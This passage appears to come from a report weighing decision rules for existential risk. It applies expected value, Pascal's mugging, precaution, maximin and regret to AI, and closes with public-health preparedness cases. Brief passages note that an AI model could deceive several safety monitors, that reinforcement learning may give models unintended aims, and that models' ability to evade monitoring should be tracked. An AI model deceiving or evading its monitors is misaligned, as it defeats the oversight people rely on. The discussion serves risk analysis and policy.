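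His other objections are stronger. A theory that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if it has only a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting the Earth. The theorem also does not include policies. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes make no difference to which measure a government should choose, however much they add to the expected loss.

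In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that economists can easily remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail. But the recommended policy then depends heavily on where they set the limit, and there is little evidence for where it should be. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many different assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell politicians how much the answer changes.

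If only people alive today count, extinction can kill at most 8.2 billion people, so the expected loss is finite and most of the disagreement is about the probability of extinction. If future people count as well, the loss has no obvious upper limit.

### People who do not yet exist

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

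Whether he was right depends on whether it is a loss when people never exist. On what Parfit called the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Never existing harms no one, so extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to the people alive at the time. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and notes that people talk about being good ancestors.

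Economists usually give future benefits less weight the further off they are. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that Christopher Columbus would count for more than everyone now alive. Leigh takes this as a reason not to discount lives the way we discount money.

If future lives are not discounted, even a tiny reduction in existential risk can have a very large expected value. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives about 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future people, more than a million times the number alive today. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives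 in expectation.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much for a democratic government to use it. It would support cutting pensions and medical care to build permanently isolated underground colonies, even if they lowered the risk only very slightly. Most voters don't care about future generations that much, and would vote out a government that acted as if they did. This objection is political and leaves open whether Bostrom's reasoning is correct. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to take most of the important measures anyway.

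In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions this reasoning. He argues that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk less valuable, because a humanity that survives this century may well die out in the next. People who think the risk is high usually conclude instead that reducing it is enormously valuable.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives has a value of *v*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

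*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* ÷ *r*.

Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting that value by *r*, so it is worth *r* × *v* ÷ *r*, or *v*. This means that however high the risk is, eliminating it for one century is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom's figure therefore requires the risk to become very low in later centuries and stay there. The table assumes ten billion lives per century and shows how many lives would be saved by cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points.

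| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries, if humanity survives this one | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 60 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 billion |

The first row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century, which Leigh also cites. Even in that row, counting future people multiplies Gowers's eight million by about seven. But the figure in the last row is more than 1,600 times the figure in the first, and the assumptions behind them differ only in what happens after this century.

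The "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. *High risk low reward* calls it a questionable assumption without good support. One possible reason to accept it is that well-behaved superhuman AI systems might protect people from later threats. But those systems would have to keep guarding against engineered diseases, wars and unforeseen dangers for thousands of years.

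Even a very small risk adds up over the timescales Bostrom had in mind. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that with a 0.001% chance of extinction per thousand years, humanity would have about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

Even someone who doubts the hypothesis can't ignore it. If they give the last row of the table even a 1% chance, that row contributes a billion expected lives, many more than the first row would. The small chance of a very long future then outweighs everything they think is likely. Many people are suspicious of arguments with that structure.

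### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom illustrated this suspicion in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue based on an idea of Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger asks how unlikely and raises the promised reward until it makes up for the low probability. Suppose Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day of life and thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. A promise of two trillion happy days is then worth two happy days in expectation, twice as much as the wallet.

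Something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability he assigns to receiving the reward falls as fast as the reward rises. That may be true of muggers, but it need not be true in general.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every way of resolving the problem has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, someone who is about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing, which seems an excellent trade. They can then exchange that ticket for one that gives 100 years, with another 0.1% chance of failure, and keep trading on the same terms. After 50,000 trades they hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working,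 and they will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they approve of every trade and of the final result. Such a person will also pay the mugger. A person who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they turn down a reward ten times as large, or even a million times as large, to avoid a slightly higher chance of getting nothing. The only other possibility is to approve of each trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

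Bradley Monton accepts a form of timidity in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Maximising expected value makes sense for someone who faces similar gambles often enough for the wins and losses to average out. But a person lives only once, and someone who keeps accepting one-in-a-trillion gambles will almost certainly end up with nothing. The naturalist Buffon had already proposed in the eighteenth century that people ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day.

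Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off can mean treating nearly identical cases very differently. If the cut-off is one in a million, a chance just above it might justify a huge sacrifice, while a chance just below it would justify none. The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1-in-1,000 risk of dying in an accident is worth taking seriously, but it combines the risks of thousands of more specific accidents, each of which might fall below the cut-off.

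Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that it is better to count tiny probabilities in full. He compares a charity that will certainly save one life with speculative research that has a minuscule chance of making possible an enormous number of happy lives. He uses "fanaticism" for the view that the research is better if that number is large enough. He accepts that this sounds wrong, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

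One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that extra happy lives add less and less value as their total number grows, so that no reward is large enough to outweigh a very low probability. But then the value of helping people now depends on how many happy lives there have already been. Someone deciding between the two charities might need to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though the decision can't affect those lives. Wilkinson also shows that people who reject fanaticism can be forced to choose one option even though they know that learning more would make them prefer the other, whatever they learned.

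A government considering AI risk does not have to wait for philosophers to resolve this, because most estimates of the probability of the catastrophe itself are far from tiny. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is well above even Buffon's limit. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would still have to take it seriously.

The chance that one person's effort prevents the catastrophe may still be tiny. Suppose that Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and that every dollar contributes equally. A person who contributes $1,000 then has a chance of about 1 in 400 billion of averting it. Under Monton's rule, the government could therefore have reason to pay for the programme even though each citizen would have to treat their own contribution as worthless.

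The citizen is more like a voter than like Pascal, because an election is decided by millions of votes together and rarely by one. If everybody contributes to the programme, its chance of success rises to 1 in 1,000, but the mugger is almost certainly lying even if everybody gives him a wallet. The citizen also doesn't need an enormous number of future people to justify contributing, since on these assumptions the programme saves at least five million living people in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 each.

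The same is true of a career. If 10,000 researchers would together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point (again an invented figure), each has on average a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and saves 8,200 lives in expectation. A cautious person may still prefer work that will certainly help someone. But if all 10,000 reason that way, nobody does the research, and the risk stays one percentage point higher.

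Some arguments about AI do resemble the mugger's. Suppose someone thinks that all AI safety work combined would lower the risk of extinction by only one in a trillion. In expectation, the work would save less than a hundredth of a life if we count only people alive today, but 10,000 lives if we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people. The argument for the work then depends entirely on trusting a probability far too small for anyone to estimate, and on a future that humanity may have little chance of reaching.

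## Choosing without an agreed probability

Comparing expected losses requires a probability, and a government may have to act on AI before people agree on one. Several decision rules avoid this problem by using only the possible outcomes of each option, or by testing the options against many possible futures.

Suppose a government can let AI development proceed, slow it down or stop it, and AI will turn out to be either safe or catastrophic. The payoffs below are invented. Slowing down gives up some of the benefits, but if AI is dangerous, people have a 92% chance of noticing in time. The payoff from slowing down when AI is dangerous is therefore 8% of −1,000, or −80.

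| Option | Payoff if AI is safe | Payoff if AI is catastrophic | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 70 | −80 | 80 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With these payoffs, someone who maximises expected payoff should proceed if the chance of catastrophe is below about 3.2%, slow down if it is between 3.2% and 47%, and stop if it is higher. A person who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would therefore proceed, and one who accepts the typical AI researcher's 5% would slow down.

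### Precaution and maximin

Under the **precautionary principle**, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to the table, this rules out one argument for proceeding but doesn't settle whether to slow down or stop. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which would mean stopping.

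The best argument for precaution is that proof of harm often arrives too late, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, apply precaution strictly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit several existing models exceeded, and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian control.

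Drawbacks like these are the principle's main difficulty. Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some serious and uncertain danger. A ban on advanced AI might leave diseases uncured or push development into secret military programmes. To use the principle to choose, people have to decide which dangers count, and they can hardly do that without judging how likely each one is.

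**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that option is stopping, whose outcome is never below 0. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face intolerable outcomes under the other options. When those conditions don't hold, following the rule can lead to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a bad job in New York who is offered a good one in Chicago. Because the plane might crash, following maximin would mean staying in the bad job.

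Another problem with applying maximin to AI is that stopping may not guarantee a payoff of 0. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone in a world without advanced AI. If extinction is the worst outcome of every option, maximin ranks them equally.

### Regret and robustness

**Minimax regret** compares each payoff with the best one available in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret from stopping AI is 100, which occurs if AI is safe. The largest regret from slowing it down is 80, which occurs if AI is catastrophic, so the rule chooses slowing down. The rule is attractive because it counts missed benefits as well as damage, and so tends to favour a compromise.

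If the catastrophe is worth −10,000 instead of −1,000, the payoff from slowing down falls to −800, and the rule selects stopping instead of that compromise. People who disagree about how bad extinction is can therefore get different answers. Adding an option can also change the result, even if the rule doesn't select that option. Suppose the government could build shelters, with a payoff of 50 if AI is catastrophic and −100 if it is safe. The rule doesn't select the shelters, but including them raises the largest regret from slowing down to 130, so the rule now selects stopping.

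Researchers at RAND developed **robust decision making**, a method for finding an option that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. Planners have used it for water supply, where nobody knows how much rain will fall 40 years from now.

For any chance of catastrophe from 0.4% to 25% in the table, slowing down has an expected payoff within about 26 points of the best option. Proceeding falls up to 208 points short, and stopping up to 96. But if slowing down gives people only a 50% chance of noticing the danger, then at a 25% risk its expected payoff is 73 points lower than that of stopping. An analyst would then revise the plan, for example by slowing down at first and stopping if tests regularly miss dangers that appear later.

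Robust decision making is the most practical of the four rules because it shows what would make a plan fail. It also favours measures that are useful in many futures. Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction, recommends several in Scientific American, including fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and AI safety research that also reduces everyday harms. The rule's weakness is that analysts still choose the scenarios and decide what counts as acceptable. Leaving out extinction may make proceeding look robust, while requiring every plan to prevent it may rule out all of them.

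### What a delay would cost

Vermeer rejects a precautionary shutdown of AI. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that people do care about them. He is directly disputing that Rawls's second condition is met. But how much people care about the benefits doesn't determine how much risk those benefits justify.

Charles Jones, whose study of safety spending appeared earlier, dealt with that question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Write *g* for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk, and *v* for the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

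*g* > δ × *v*,

which here means as long as *v* is below 10. Jones starts with *v* at 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises until it reaches 10 and society should switch AI off.

How soon that happens depends on η, from Weitzman's calculation. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value.

| η | Years before switching AI off | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
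| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Two people who agree about AI's risks and its effect on growth can therefore still disagree about whether society should accept a 2% or a 33% chance of extinction. When η is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would justify a single gamble only if the risk of extinction were below about 14%. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that their planner's reluctance to accept any extinction risk can disappear only if wellbeing has no ceiling.

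These results depend on AI making people richer without making them live longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drops that assumption. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, since everyone now alive will die anyway without better medicine. On average, people have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

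(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% depends heavily on those distant centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. For someone with a constant yearly risk of death *m*, the discounted value of their remaining life is 1 ÷ (*m* + 0.03). That is about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. The limit would be higher if superintelligence also made life better.

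Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait before launching, since the options aren't limited to launching now or never. In his model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. If the risk from AI is 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk below about 7.7%. If the risk is below 2.5%, waiting a full year can't be worthwhile, because more people would die during the year than the extra safety could save.

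However, the model overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76% of humanity a year, less than a third of the 2.5% he assumes. The actual rate is lower because people with an average of 40 years left mostly die near the end of that period. At the actual death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.3%.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to reach the required technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much safer the pause would make AI. Companies would also have to stop just when the rewards for continuing were greatest.

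Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, lowering the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9% would justify another year's delay. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner without reducing the overall risk.

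In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in support of acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom states those caveats clearly in a note introducing the online version. He explains that he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk but set this aside, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other factors.

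Supporters of a delay argue that it keeps options open, whereas extinction ends them all. A government that stops AI development can restart it after learning more, as Scher and colleagues intend. Bostrom gives several reasons why a pause might be harder to reverse than it looks. It could turn into a permanent ban, or require a system of control that governments then keep. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making AI progress dangerously sudden once it ended. And the deaths of people waiting for a cure can't be reversed. Keeping options open is therefore a much stronger argument for a short pause with a clear condition for ending it than for an indefinite one.

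### How other industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a maximum acceptable risk and require companies to show that their risk is below it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious reactor core accident per 10,000 years of operation. Aviation authorities require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour of flight. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% risk of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with such standards.

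The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what the limit for AI should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has two kinds of limit. No member of the public should face more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of being killed by an industrial activity. The chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

Extinction would kill everyone, so the first limit would allow an extinction risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. The second limit is stricter for larger accidents. If regulators hold the expected number of deaths constant, an accident that killed 8.2 billion people would have to be rarer than about 1 in 820 billion a year. The superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is below the first limit but about 40 million times the second. Hubinger's estimate, about 1% a year, exceeds both.

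A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole world. Ten companies that each stayed just below 1 in 10,000 would together impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Proving that a system meets the limit would be even harder. Aircraft engineers can measure how often parts fail and add backups. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI safeguards are unlikely to be independent, because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others.

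Nuclear engineers have far better models and data than anyone has for AI, yet reactors have still fallen short of the US benchmark. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though not all of them were built to US standards. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate such a figure, so a rule requiring proof that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would today amount to a ban.

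### Limits on what AI can do

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting AI's abilities, which developers can measure, instead of its risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

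The suggested measure is **perplexity**, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower perplexity is better. Models actually predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's scores even though they would help its competitors.

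Those scores show why a limit might matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below the latest model's value would have taken about four and a half years to reach at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

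Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model learns in the second, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and completing tasks.

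The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower overall, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

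Kaplan also warns that developers could change their training so that a model's perplexity looked worse without making the model weaker. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

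Measures like these still require someone to judge risk by deciding which score is too dangerous without better safeguards. But they may make agreement easier. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control should expect developers to pass the safety tests, so the limit would do little to hold them back. Someone who expects developers to fail would want the limit for that reason. Both can support the same rule without agreeing on p(doom), as long as they trust the tests.

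Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal has no first limit, no inspector and no penalty. Downes (2026), an education technology writer, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The proposal may still be a useful starting point, but without those details a company could interpret the rule however it liked.

Outside inspection is the hardest of these to arrange. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company to check the figures. METR had already investigated the first of these subjects there. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could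 publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

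## How public health prepares for rare disasters alongside daily work

Public health agencies have had to act on unlikely and disputed dangers for decades. They prepare for pandemics and attacks that may never come, using much of the same staff and money they need for measles, tuberculosis and food poisoning.

### Everyday capacity and standby capacity

Preparing for an emergency includes disease surveillance, which means collecting reports of illness and watching for unusual patterns. It also includes building surge capacity, the ability to test or treat far more people than usual at short notice.

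| Part | Everyday use | Use in a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease surveillance | Spotting measles, food poisoning and seasonal flu | Noticing a new disease early |
| Laboratories | Diagnosing patients | Identifying the pathogen and testing people exposed to it |
| Trained staff | Vaccinating, tracing contacts of tuberculosis patients | Tracing, isolating and treating |
| Communication | Advice on vaccines and local outbreaks | Telling people what to do, correcting rumours |
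| Surge capacity | Little, apart from busy winters | Extra beds, staff and tests |
| Stockpiles | Almost none | Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment |
| Exercises | Finding faults in plans | None directly |

Surveillance, laboratories, trained staff and communication earn their keep every day. Surge capacity, stockpiles and exercises bring little benefit until a disaster happens, so the case for them depends much more on how likely the disaster is. Let *c* be the yearly cost of some capacity, *b* its everyday benefit and *p* the yearly chance of a disaster. The capacity pays for itself if its benefit in a disaster is more than

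(*c* − *b*) ÷ *p*.

Suppose a stockpile and a laboratory each cost $10 million a year, and the chance of a disaster is 1% a year. The stockpile is useful only in a disaster, so to justify its cost it has to provide $1 billion of benefit when one happens. If the laboratory provides $9 million of everyday benefit a year, it has to provide only $100 million in a disaster. If its everyday benefit exceeds its cost, it is worth having however unlikely a disaster is, so people don't have to agree on the probability.

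**All-hazards preparedness** means building emergency capacity that serves many kinds of disaster, which raises *p*. If the stockpile helped in five unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance a year, the chance of needing it in a given year would be about 4.9%, and it would have to be worth only about $204 million each time. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* makes a similar case for general defences against infection, which help whether someone releases a pathogen by accident or on purpose. The approach has limits because some protection has to be specific, as with a smallpox vaccine, which doesn't protect against influenza.

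In *The Ultimate Resource*, the infectious disease physician Amesh Adalja argues for wider testing of sick people, because doctors often treat pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis without finding out which microbe caused them. The first Covid-19 cases in Wuhan looked like influenza, which delayed their identification by weeks. Health authorities in Guinea took three months to recognise Ebola in the outbreak that began in 2013. Old blood samples later showed that the virus had been in West Africa for over a decade, undetected among cases of Lassa fever. Adalja calls wider testing a "no regret" investment because it would also help doctors choose the right treatment.

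Exercises can show whether such testing would work. Ball (2025), in *Why Should Clinicians Care About Infectious Disease Existential Hazards?*, describes one in which 11 laboratories in several countries had to identify an unknown pathogen. Six recognised that it was a new virus, and five worked out that it came from the brown rat. Ball takes this as a sign that many leading laboratories could identify a new virus in a real outbreak, although five of the 11 failed to do so in the exercise.

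### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, US laboratories found that recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, had caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. More than 200 had been infected. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an inside account of what followed. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which ran the vaccination programme, and lost his job soon after it ended, so he is not a neutral witness.

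Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised them, which would have delayed production by several months. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus. The CDC recommended vaccinating the whole population, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of its advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but keep it in storage.

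Clinics vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks, and the epidemic never came. Monitoring found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government halted the programme on 16 December. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases among 45 million people. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, which implies 14 to 45 deaths.

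The fact that no epidemic came doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 10,000 lives if the virus had spread (an invented figure). Even with 45 deaths from side effects, the programme would have saved lives on average if the chance of an epidemic was above 0.45%. Officials thought a pandemic could come at any moment, and the budget of $137 million was small compared with the cost of one.

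A better criticism is that clinics began giving the vaccine when there was no sign of the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Storing it would have avoided the side effects, but if the virus had then spread, vaccinating all 218 million Americans at 4.5 million a week would have taken about 11 months, and the epidemic could have passed by then. Sencer and Millar defend the programme as a whole but accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". They also think it was a mistake to launch the programme as a presidential initiative, which made it harder to change or stop. Officials could have reduced both problems by announcing at the start what evidence would make them begin, pause or end vaccination.

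The programme also lost public trust over legal liability, a problem its planners had foreseen. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. A government official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and many people concluded that something was wrong with the vaccine.

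### Smallpox in 2003

The next large US programme of this kind guarded against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the government feared that someone might use the virus as a weapon. In December 2002 it announced a plan to vaccinate 500,000 military personnel and 500,000 health and emergency workers, according to PBS (2003).

The military came close to its target within months. Civilian vaccinations had reached 38,004 by 25 July 2003, and only 1,575 more civilians were vaccinated over the following year, according to *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*. The total was about 8% of the civilian goal.

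Reports of heart problems after vaccination deterred many people, according to Relias Media's *IOM*. Health workers had also never received a clear reason to accept the risk. Most of those surveyed in 2002 had supported a limited programme, but a committee convened by the National Academies later found that the government had given no explicit scientific or public health rationale for the one it launched.

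In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), the CDC economist Martin Meltzer compared the risk of serious side effects from the vaccine with the risk of catching smallpox. For an ordinary member of the public, the vaccine was the greater danger even if there was a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that initially infected 1,000 people. A health worker should accept vaccination only if the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 1,000 and their own chance of meeting an infectious patient was above 1 in 100. For a member of an outbreak investigation team, with a 40% chance of meeting such a patient, a 1-in-16,000 chance of an attack was enough to justify vaccination.

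A very low probability could therefore justify vaccinating a few specialised teams, but vaccinating half a million people required a much higher one. Without an official estimate, each worker had to guess the probability. Health departments also had to run the clinics largely with existing staff, which took people away from routine work.

Brian Strom, who chaired the committee, told HealthDay (2005) that the programme had damaged the credibility of federal health officials without showing how well prepared the country was. In August 2003 he had already urged the government to shift its attention from vaccination to "preparedness in general". An outbreak of monkeypox, a disease related to smallpox, had shown the need for this in May and June of that year. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) treats the outbreak as a test of the country's preparations.

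### Ebola in Nigeria in 2014

On 20 July 2014 a traveller with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital. *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria* reports that observers feared a "potential apocalyptic urban outbreak".

Nigeria had opened an emergency centre for polio in October 2012, with a single manager, clear responsibilities and daily data. Three days after the traveller landed, officials set up an Ebola centre on the same model. The polio centre's deputy manager ran it, and several polio staff joined him. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, report that the team followed 894 people who might have caught the virus and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms, or about 21 visits each, which matches the 21 days of daily checks that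 Ebola requires. The outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths.

*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes what the Ebola response team reused from the polio programme. All five of the World Health Organization's polio staff in Lagos worked on Ebola, and 25 more came from other states. Contact tracers reported their findings by mobile phone, using a method the polio programme had developed to track its vaccination teams. Staff with years of experience persuading reluctant parents to accept a polio vaccine had to persuade frightened people to accept daily checks.

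Nigeria was not fully prepared for Ebola. Money arrived slowly, and the isolation ward opened late because few Nigerian health workers were trained or willing to care for Ebola patients. False press reports frightened people far from the outbreak, some of whom drank large amounts of salt water to protect themselves.

Both accounts come largely from people whose organisations ran the response. Nigeria was also lucky in one respect, because the traveller was so ill on arrival that he went straight to a hospital, where doctors suspected Ebola when treatment for malaria failed. But luck can't explain the whole outcome, since the team also stopped a second cluster of cases, which began when one of his contacts secretly flew to Port Harcourt, another large city.

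There is little sign that borrowing staff set back the fight against polio. Nigeria's wild polio cases fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*, though health workers discovered in 2016 that some transmission had gone unnoticed.

### Covid-19 and preparedness scores

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Within a few months Covid-19 was spreading through both, and more than a million Americans eventually died of it. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, lost a far smaller share of its people to the disease than either country.

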